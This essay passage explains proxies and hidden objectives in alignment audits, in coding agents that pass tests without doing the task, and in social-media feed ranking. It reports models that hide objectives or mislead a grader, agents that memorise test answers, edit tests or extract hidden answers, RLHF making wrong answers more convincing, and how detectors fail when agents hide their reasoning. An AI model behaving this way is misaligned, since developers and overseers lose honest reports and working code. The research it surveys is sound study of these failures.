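activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + constant.

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. For any one word, nearly all the f values are zero, so a person can examine the few that are not. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages in which it is strongest and describes what they have in common. If a feature labelled "flaws in reward models" is active while the model writes an omelette recipe, the auditor has reason to investigate why.

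Labels can also mislead. In the Llama copy, Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 most active features at the start of the assistant's turn. One was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used pointless decimals or recommended a film, and also on the invented Oxford documents. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor relying on the usual label could easily have overlooked it. The researchers did not ask an audit team to use the feature, so nobody knows whether it would have led anyone to the objective.

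The dictionary also depends on the text used to build it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the Oxford documents but failed with one trained without them. They suggest that such a tool may partly be a complicated way of searching the training data.

### Automated auditors play the same game

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the model's undisclosed objective, and there are too few experts for a large trial. Automated auditors can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single automated auditor solved the game 13% of the time. Auditors tended to fixate on their early ideas, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

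Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Pooling therefore helps roughly as much as a few extra attempts would if somebody could always recognise the right answer. Anthropic used this game while developing the auditors, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a tool that describes activations in sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions that linked the addition to known biases of reward models.

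| Auditor | Access | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams, 2025 | Weights and samples of training data | 3 of 3 |
| Human team, 2025 | Messages only | 0 of 1 |
| One automated auditor, 2025 | Chat, data search and internal tools | 13% |
| Pooled automated auditors, 2025 | Chat, data search and internal tools | 42% |
| One automated auditor, 2026 | Chat and internal tools, including written descriptions | 12–15% |
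| One automated auditor, 2026 | Chat and other internal tools | Under 3% |

The 2026 rates come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). These auditors had no access to the model's training data, and the tools for inspecting the model's internals were trained only on generic text. The 2025 and 2026 auditors used different models and software, so the two years' rates aren't directly comparable.

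The descriptions helped auditors connect odd habits to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. Some mention details that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several words and checking them with another method.

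The researchers tested one description by changing it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also told it that even numbers earned a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's activation, converted the edit back into numbers and added these to the activation. Claude gave odd numbers much more often after this, which suggests that the description reflected something that affected the answer.

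### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A test with one planted objective can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) allows a broader comparison, with 56 models made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, once with each of four training methods. The behaviours include flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and writing reward functions that contain loopholes. Some are habits rather than objectives, and only a few involve gaming.

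An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, generated by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's message, generated by a helper model | 53.2% |
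| Openings for the model's answers, generated by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Petri, described in Anthropic's *Petri open source auditing*, has one model hold many test conversations with the target while another scores the transcripts. Auditors that read its transcripts tended to follow up leads from them and missed faults they would otherwise have found. Changing the target models' activations to encourage honesty made the models confess to faults they didn't have, which sent auditors after false leads.

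Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. The auditor found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with features about regulation and government, and in 15 when the helper generated openings for the model's answers.

Auditors sometimes had useful evidence but still missed the right answer. One planted behaviour was to write code that works only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but auditors asked general questions about coding and did not check for this behaviour. In two thirds of the runs where auditors could have the model continue raw text, they never did. An interface that suggests what to try next may therefore be more useful than one that only offers another tool.

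Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly to conceal it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more strongly to conceal it. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The model in the original exercise had also learned about its objective from documents, which may have made it easier to audit.

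Because wrong guesses aren't penalised, the success rates don't show how often an auditor would flag a benign model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test that included two benign models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither benign one. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and one person's result can't provide a reliable false alarm rate.

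### Rebuilding the reward from behaviour

These audits look for an objective that someone can state in words. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover it as a reward function by comparing a tuned model with the version from before tuning. If tuning made an answer more likely, the method infers that the training rewarded it. For an answer τ to a prompt x,

R(x, τ) = β log(π_tuned(τ | x) / π_original(τ | x)) + a constant for that prompt.

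The π terms are the probabilities that the two models give the answer, and β is how strongly the training penalised departures from the original model. Suppose β is 1, and tuning makes a padded book description four times as likely and halves the probability of a concise one. Their implicit rewards are log 4 = 1.39 and log 0.5 = −0.69, each plus the same constant, so the reconstructed reward is 2.08 higher for the padded description.

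In practice, the method works without these probabilities by training a network on sets of five answers to the same prompt, one from the tuned model and four from the original. The network learns to give the tuned model's answer the highest score, and this score is the reconstructed reward. A sparse autoencoder then splits the network's internal activity into features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the score.

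To find the features involved in gaming, the method needs about 100 to 500 answers already known to be gamed. It calculates

H = (average contribution to gamed answers − average contribution overall) / standard deviation overall

and flags a feature if H is above 2 and the feature raises the score of gamed answers. Suppose a padding feature adds 0.9 to gamed answers but 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its H is 3, so the method flags it. A relevance feature that adds 1.5 to gamed answers and 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has an H of only 0.25. The method leaves it alone even though it contributes more to the score.

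Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction method on models tuned with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. This correlation measures how well the method recovers the optimisation target, not how well that target matches the intended goal. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so a reconstructed reward that fits the behaviour well may not be the one used in training.

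Each answer's detection score was the sum of the flagged features' contributions. In three kinds of gaming, a randomly chosen gamed answer scored higher than a randomly chosen sound one 86–91% of the time. The figure was 68–72% for the reward used in training and 58–79% for simple rules such as checking length. In models that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: verbosity, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

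GPT-4o wrote the labels for these features, and Beigi and colleagues report no test in which people used them. So the results don't show whether a person would catch more gaming with the scorecard. The researchers acknowledge that the method also depends on someone having already recognised the kind of gaming involved. It is better suited to tracing a known fault and finding more examples of it than to discovering an objective nobody suspects.

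### What a clean audit is worth

Marks told VentureBeat that if expert auditors fail to find a hidden goal, "that will provide some assurance". How much depends on how often they would have found one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit would find it 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still

0.10 × 0.58 / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 6%.

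The 42% figure comes from a planted objective, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that training on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. But an accidental fault may be easier to find if nobody has spent months hiding it.

Models can also learn to hide their objectives without anyone training them to do so. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks began to hide its objectives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found another case of concealment during training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro after being told not to, then added a line stating that it had used none. Written descriptions of its activations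 suggested that it meant the line to mislead a grader, though its output never mentioned one. Without these descriptions, an inspector could still have caught the broken rule by checking the code, but would have had less evidence about why it happened.

Few outsiders could repeat most of these investigations. The public can ask a commercial model questions, but usually can't read its activations or search its training data. Even the most successful methods in AuditBench, which use only what a model writes, require more control than an ordinary chat window offers. Beigi and colleagues' method needs only sampled answers, but it compares answers from before and after tuning, and companies often don't release the earlier model. Ordinary chat still had a 35.5% success rate in AuditBench, so outsiders could find some faults, especially those visible in everyday answers, such as flattery.

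### Correcting what an audit finds

Identifying a model's objective doesn't change it, and training the model against the evidence can make matters worse by hiding the objective. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama copy to resist questioning, its confessions fell to nearly zero, but it exploited the invented preferences as much as before. If a developer treated confessions as the fault and trained them away, the same questions would no longer reveal the problem, but the model would still have it. After a repair, the developer needs to measure the unwanted behaviour itself, preferably on cases that the repair didn't use.

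Auditors can sometimes trace unwanted behaviour to a cause that developers can remove. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating users as native speakers of that language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

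When nobody can trace the cause to particular data, the model has to be corrected with more training. Beigi and colleagues subtracted the flagged features from the reconstructed reward and trained the model on the result. In a test with a known measure of true quality, that measure rose from 3.52 to 4.38, and the gap between it and the proxy score fell from 1.86 to 0.41. A model that had learned to be too cautious went from refusing 23.4% of harmless requests to refusing 8.2%, and it still refused about 90% of harmful ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that automated researchers also reduced ten known kinds of failure by proposing new training methods and data. The automated researchers optimised for several public safety benchmarks, so those benchmarks are proxies too.

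## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code, and developers commonly let it work until a set of automated tests passes. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. Developers can read, run and change these tests, so they can often see what the agent is optimising for, whereas auditors of a language model have to infer what it learned to pursue. But agents still find ways to pass the tests without doing the task.

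### A program that remembers the answers

Suppose a library charges 10p for each day a book is overdue, up to a maximum of £5. The librarian asks an agent for a program that calculates the fine, and supplies three tests: 30p for 3 days, £1 for 10 days and £5 for 80 days. The agent could write a program that returns 30p if the number of days is 3, £1 if it is 10 and £5 otherwise. This program passes every test but would charge £5 instead of 10p for a book that is one day late.

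The librarian could catch this with a test the agent has never seen, such as £2 for 20 days. She could also change a visible test from 10 days to 11 and its expected answer to £1.10. Or she could read the agent's changes, much as AlphaEvolve's users inspected the mathematical object behind a score. Reading the changes would also show her whether the agent had edited the tests.

However, a failed test doesn't always mean the agent was gaming the tests. Suppose the program charges 10p a day for the first 60 days and £5 after that. It passes all the tests so far but charges £5.50 for 55 days. The agent may have misunderstood the rule or written just enough to pass.

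In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how often such checks go wrong. They gave three commercial agents hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests, but held back up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents wrote nine programs that passed the visible tests but failed an unseen one. Four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, two contained memorised answers, and three used shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general. Three other programs used shortcuts that also passed the unseen tests, because the full set of tests had gaps.

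A check for edited test files also raised false alarms. One agent deleted the testing script six times although its programs were correct, probably because it had learned to tidy up. Language models did better as judges. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the 145 problems and missed no known case. But the researchers had only 12 confirmed cases, and they did not read most of the programs that no check had flagged.

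Faulty tests made gaming much more common. Nine other problems had tests that contradicted the task or rejected valid answers. The agents memorised answers in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the rest.

### The gap between visible and unseen tests

Unseen tests can also show how far apparent progress exceeds real progress. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use the difference

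gap = share of visible tests passed − share of unseen tests passed.

The 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the unseen tests combine features without adding requirements. In a database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups records, while an unseen test does both in one query.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. Claude Code's averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks that need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those that need more than 25,000.

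Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it comes from agents trying and failing to make features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, and lack of skill explains this at least as well as gaming the tests does. A dashboard could use the gap to flag programs for a person to inspect, but the gap alone is not enough evidence that an agent cheated.

Adding tests helps only if the new tests are correct. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 runs from a coding model's training data. In 19.4% of them, the agent's change to the code passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the task. When language models wrote extra tests to catch such changes, 61.9% of those tests failed on the correct fix. Developers can catch these faulty tests by running each new test on a program known to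 be correct.

A pass on a generated test is much weaker evidence than a failure. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) found that 82% of the patches rejected because of a failed test were faulty, but only 30% of those accepted after a pass were good. A display that gives a green tick and a red cross equal weight hides this difference.

### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators face the same problem when a model cheats on their tasks, because they have to decide how to count those runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, reported in June that this decision determined its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds on half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

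METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

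| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 3/10 if cheating counts as failure, 3/6 if those runs are discarded and 7/10 if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule, about 20 under the second and above 20 under the third.

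Each rule for scoring runs where the model cheated can mislead. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards the exploit. Discarding the runs could leave an easier set of tasks, because a model may cheat mostly on those it can't solve. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

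METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

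A display should therefore show the score under each rule for counting cheating, with its uncertainty and the number of runs affected. It should also link to those runs so that readers can check whether they involved cheating. If the three scores are similar, the choice of rule hardly matters, but if they range from 11 to 270 hours, readers shouldn't rely on any of them. The display can't correct for undetected cheating, which counts as success under all three rules.

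### A benchmark with broken tasks

The model broke the rules in METR's evaluation, but a score can also mislead because the tests are wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real software. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

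An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and studying earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five software engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken, or 34.1%. The audit found four main kinds of fault, which the library program can illustrate.

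| Fault | Invented example | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests reject any program that doesn't use a function name the request never mentioned | Too low |
| Underspecified request | A hidden test requires free returns for children, which the request left out | Too low |
| Tests that cover too little | The only test is 30p for 3 days | Too high |
| Misleading request | The request sets a maximum of £4, but the tests use £5 | Too low |

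The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. The top model passed about 587, so at least 75 of its passes, or about one in eight, must have been on broken tasks. Those passes are doubtful evidence of skill, because some of the tasks may have had weak tests, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered details that the request left out.

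The true share of broken tasks is uncertain, because OpenAI's detailed reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set in which 15–24% of tasks were judged unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also gamed the benchmark by copying solutions from the projects' histories, and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it for that reason.

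A benchmark display could let users exclude tasks with known faults and see how the score changes. It would have to keep the original score and record the reason for each exclusion, because otherwise a developer could exclude the tasks her model fails.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Developers who can't trust tests can still be misled if they rely on people to judge the work, because a model trained on human approval can learn to get approval for wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this by asking people to judge answers from the same models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

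In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. In the second task, the model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were correct.

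Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The reward matched people's judgements almost as well as two people's judgements matched each other.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
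|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, the share of answers that people approved rose after training, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but many of the wrong programs now passed every test they wrote. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators depended more on testing.

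When Wen and colleagues trained models on full correctness instead, their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. The models were small by current standards and the time limits were short, so the percentages may not apply to today's agents or to developers with more time.

The experiment is one of the few that directly measure how often people fail to spot wrong answers that a trained model has made more convincing. But all evaluators used the same interface, so it doesn't show whether a different display would have helped them.

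### Developers with tests and specifications in view

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

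The maintainers didn't treat a pass as proof, but the study didn't measure whether they could detect gaming. They rejected many patches for style and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. No group of maintainers reviewed the patches without knowing the test result.

Developers could instead check a short statement of what the code should do. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a condition that a program's output must satisfy, such as "the fine is never more than £5". Participants saw a function, which they were told to assume was correct, and judged whether an assertion written by a language model described it accurately.

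Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for this function required repeats to be kept, so it rejected some correct outputs, but only 10% of participants noticed.

Plain-language explanations didn't help overall. Participants were right 54.3% of the time when an explanation left out part of the assertion, compared with 62.7% when there was no explanation, although Kaufman and colleagues treat this comparison as anecdotal. Confidence rose significantly, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The study contained no gamed programs, but it is relevant when an agent writes its own tests, because if people accept half of the faulty assertions, the agent can work towards a faulty target that a person has approved.

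Surveys suggest that many developers make little use of tests when they check an agent's work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of 203 developers said they compared the code with the requirements and 56% inspected the changes, but only 38% relied on automated tests. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Among the scientists in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% described running the code to see whether it worked, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers working with an agent tested or debugged by hand in 21 of 33 tasks.

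Warnings could direct developers' attention to suspicious changes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of tampering such as skipped tests and edited expected outputs. *FrogNano* (2026) lists two others, new tests that can't fail and claims that tests passed when the record contains no passing run. These signs are easy to display beside the code, but none of these studies compared developers who saw such warnings with developers who didn't.

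### What the prompt leaves out

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) argue that an agent can game a task even when there is no formal test. They treat a user's prompt as a proxy for her intent, which also includes assumptions she never states and alternatives she has already rejected. For example, if she asks an agent to maximise test coverage, it could write tests that run every line of code without checking any results. Belenky and colleagues suggest asking what the task left unspecified in each case of gaming. An interface could use the answer to propose a missing requirement.

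Belenky and colleagues' experiment addresses the narrower problem of detecting agents that exploit automatic checkers. It uses data from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded runs on command-line tasks. For the runs in which agents exploit the checker, Terminal-Wrench's creators told the agents to cheat, then had a language model rewrite the agents' messages to remove references to that instruction. Belenky and colleagues dropped about a third of these runs because they still contained such references.

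The detector is a small neural network that turns each run into a list of 128 numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for runs with the same three labels, which record whether the checker rewarded the agent, whether the agent gamed the checker, and whether someone had told the agent to do so. A simple statistical model then converts each list into a probability that the agent gamed the checker.

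Belenky and colleagues' detector caught 83% of the gamed runs at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. On a smaller set without the hardest honest runs, it caught 91%, while GPT-5.4 caught 71% as a judge. They estimate that the detector costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run as GPT-5.4.

These figures depend on the agent's written reasoning. When the researchers removed it and left only the commands and their output, the detector caught 9% of gamed runs. A detector trained without the reasoning caught 23%. Rewording the reasoning in neutral technical language let 7 of 30 gamed runs escape detection. An agent that doesn't write down what it is doing, or describes it in innocent terms, would therefore be much harder to catch.

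False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use. Gamed runs made up about a third of the test set. If only 20 of a developer's 1,000 runs were gamed, the detector would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag 49 others, so only about one warning in four would be right.

Belenky and colleagues did not test the detector with users, but they identified which actions raised a run's score by deleting each action and scoring the run again. In gamed runs, more than half of the total effect came from the first fifth of the run, where agents often inspected the checker before exploiting it. A display could take the developer straight to those commands, which would be quicker than reading the whole record. But Kaufman and colleagues' results are a reason to measure her accuracy as well as her confidence, because a partial explanation could make her surer of a wrong judgement.

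## Feed controls and the ranking objective behind them

Developers can open the tests that their coding agents work towards, but social media users usually can't see the figures used to rank posts in their feeds. The feed's ranking objective is probably the optimisation target these users encounter most often.

To build a feed, a platform first collects posts that a user could see. A model then predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, such as clicking or replying. The ranking program multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. This weighted sum is the ranking objective. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of action, including retweeting,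 replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

### How one weight reverses the order

Suppose a platform has two posts to show a user and makes these predictions about her:

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a new novel | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.6 minutes |
| Angry post about library fines | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.4 minutes |

The weights are 1 for a click, 10 for a reply and 0.5 for each minute of viewing. The totals are then:

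- review: 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70
- angry post: 0.10 × 1 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.10

The angry post comes first. If the platform lowers the weight for a reply from 10 to 2, the review scores 0.62 and the angry post 0.46, so the order reverses. The order switches at a weight of about 4.3. The posts and predictions are the same in both cases, and the user sees only the order.

Replies are a proxy for interest, but a reply from an annoyed user counts as much as one from a user who enjoyed the post. If the feed gets more replies by showing people posts they would rather not see, it is gaming the objective.

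### Reporting, editing and choosing

Platforms let users report an unwanted item, edit the interests the platform has inferred, or choose a different ranking objective. The first two can change the predictions but not the weights. A user who asks for fewer posts about libraries may stop seeing the one about fines, but the high weight on replies will still boost angry posts about bus fares.

Buttons for reporting an unwanted item are the oldest and most familiar feed controls. TikTok has a "not interested" button, and YouTube had one in 2022, along with buttons to dislike a video or block recommendations from a channel.

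Instagram added the second kind in December 2025. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), users can read an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and type in what they want to see more or less of. Since June 2026, the tool has covered the main feed, short videos and the Explore page. A label such as "From Running" marks posts that Instagram recommended because of one of these topics. The label shows the topic, but not which actions Instagram expected from the user or how much each one counted. TikTok already offered topic controls when Instagram launched its tool, according to Engadget's *Instagram will let you control which topics its algorithm recommends*.

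The third kind is less common. At the time of Milli and colleagues' study, Twitter users could already switch to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Meta's *User Control* lists a Facebook feed of friends' updates and custom feeds on Threads for chosen topics or people. These mainly change which posts are eligible, not how the platform ranks them. Bluesky, a smaller network, went further in 2023 by letting people build feeds with their own ranking rules and letting other users choose between them. A Bluesky user who can program could therefore lower the weight on replies, which none of the other controls described here would let her do.

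### What YouTube's buttons changed

Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested whether four of YouTube's controls changed its recommendations. They did the study for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers donated data through a browser extension that recorded the videos YouTube recommended to them.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes how the extension randomly assigned volunteers to six groups. Five groups got an extra "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube, and the sixth did not. In four of the five, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals. In the other, the placebo group, it did nothing. The placebo group's results show how many unwanted videos would have come back anyway.

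Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the volunteer had rejected. Research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model estimated the similarity of the rest, about 163 million pairs. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the results for high-risk pairs that the assistants had checked:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
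|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every 100 bad recommendations in the placebo group, a similar group would still get about 89 if its members pressed "Not interested" and about 57 if they blocked the channel. Blocking may have worked best partly because similar videos often come from the same channel. One volunteer's watch history included a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. The volunteer removed it, and YouTube recommended it again within about two months.

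Because volunteers were assigned to groups at random, this is good evidence that the buttons had some effect, and that most of them had little. It is less clear how large the effect should have been. Mozilla acknowledges that one rejection may not justify removing a whole topic, and that a volunteer's later viewing may have given YouTube a reason to recommend it again. Only 6,147 of the volunteers rejected any video, and people who install such an extension may be unusually dissatisfied with their recommendations.

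Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 people about the controls. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% saw no change in their recommendations, 27.6% said the unwanted videos had stopped, and 23% reported mixed results. Mozilla's conclusion that users feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all is therefore too strong.

Regulators have since found a similar weakness at TikTok. In November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, reported on an investigation of about 20,000 videos and the company's internal documents. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, "not interested" stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them,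 so outsiders can't check its result as they can Mozilla's.

People also have to find a control before they can use it. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University studied Instagram's safety tools for young people and judged that 66% either didn't work or were too hard for a young person to find (reported in Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*).

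### Engagement compared with what users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether the ranking objective itself needed correcting, whereas Mozilla tested whether users could correct their recommendations. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers call this rating the user's stated preference.

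Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. The engagement tweets were also more partisan, and more of them attacked the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about their opponents.

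Participants valued the engagement tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. On the same assumption, they would want the engagement tweet more in about 52% of random pairs. For political tweets, the engagement ranking did worse than chronological order by 0.18 standard deviations.

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking was clearly an improvement by that measure, but judged by what users said they wanted, its benefit was close to zero overall and negative for political content. This is strong evidence that the optimisation target differs from the intended goal, but weaker evidence of how much, because the data on time and preferences come from different studies with different users. Milli and colleagues' participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats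 than Twitter users in a national survey, and their study covered only two weeks.

Engagement ranking also affects the chronological feed, because over time it influences which accounts people follow and what they post. The comparison between the two feeds may therefore understate the ranking's long-term effects.

### Stated preferences are also a proxy

Milli and colleagues' conclusion depends on people's answers being a reliable guide to what they want. Someone may say she wants long articles about public policy because she would like to be a person who reads them, but then skip every one. Her clicks may then be a better guide than her answers. Participants in the study also had to answer the same questions for each of about 20 tweets, so some may have become careless despite the attention checks.

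Ratings of single posts also miss harm that builds up over many posts. European officials told reporters that dieting videos could seem harmless one at a time but became damaging through repetition. A user could approve of each video and still be worse off after watching 200.

The researchers tested stated preferences as an alternative objective. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and fewer partisan tweets and attacks on political opponents.

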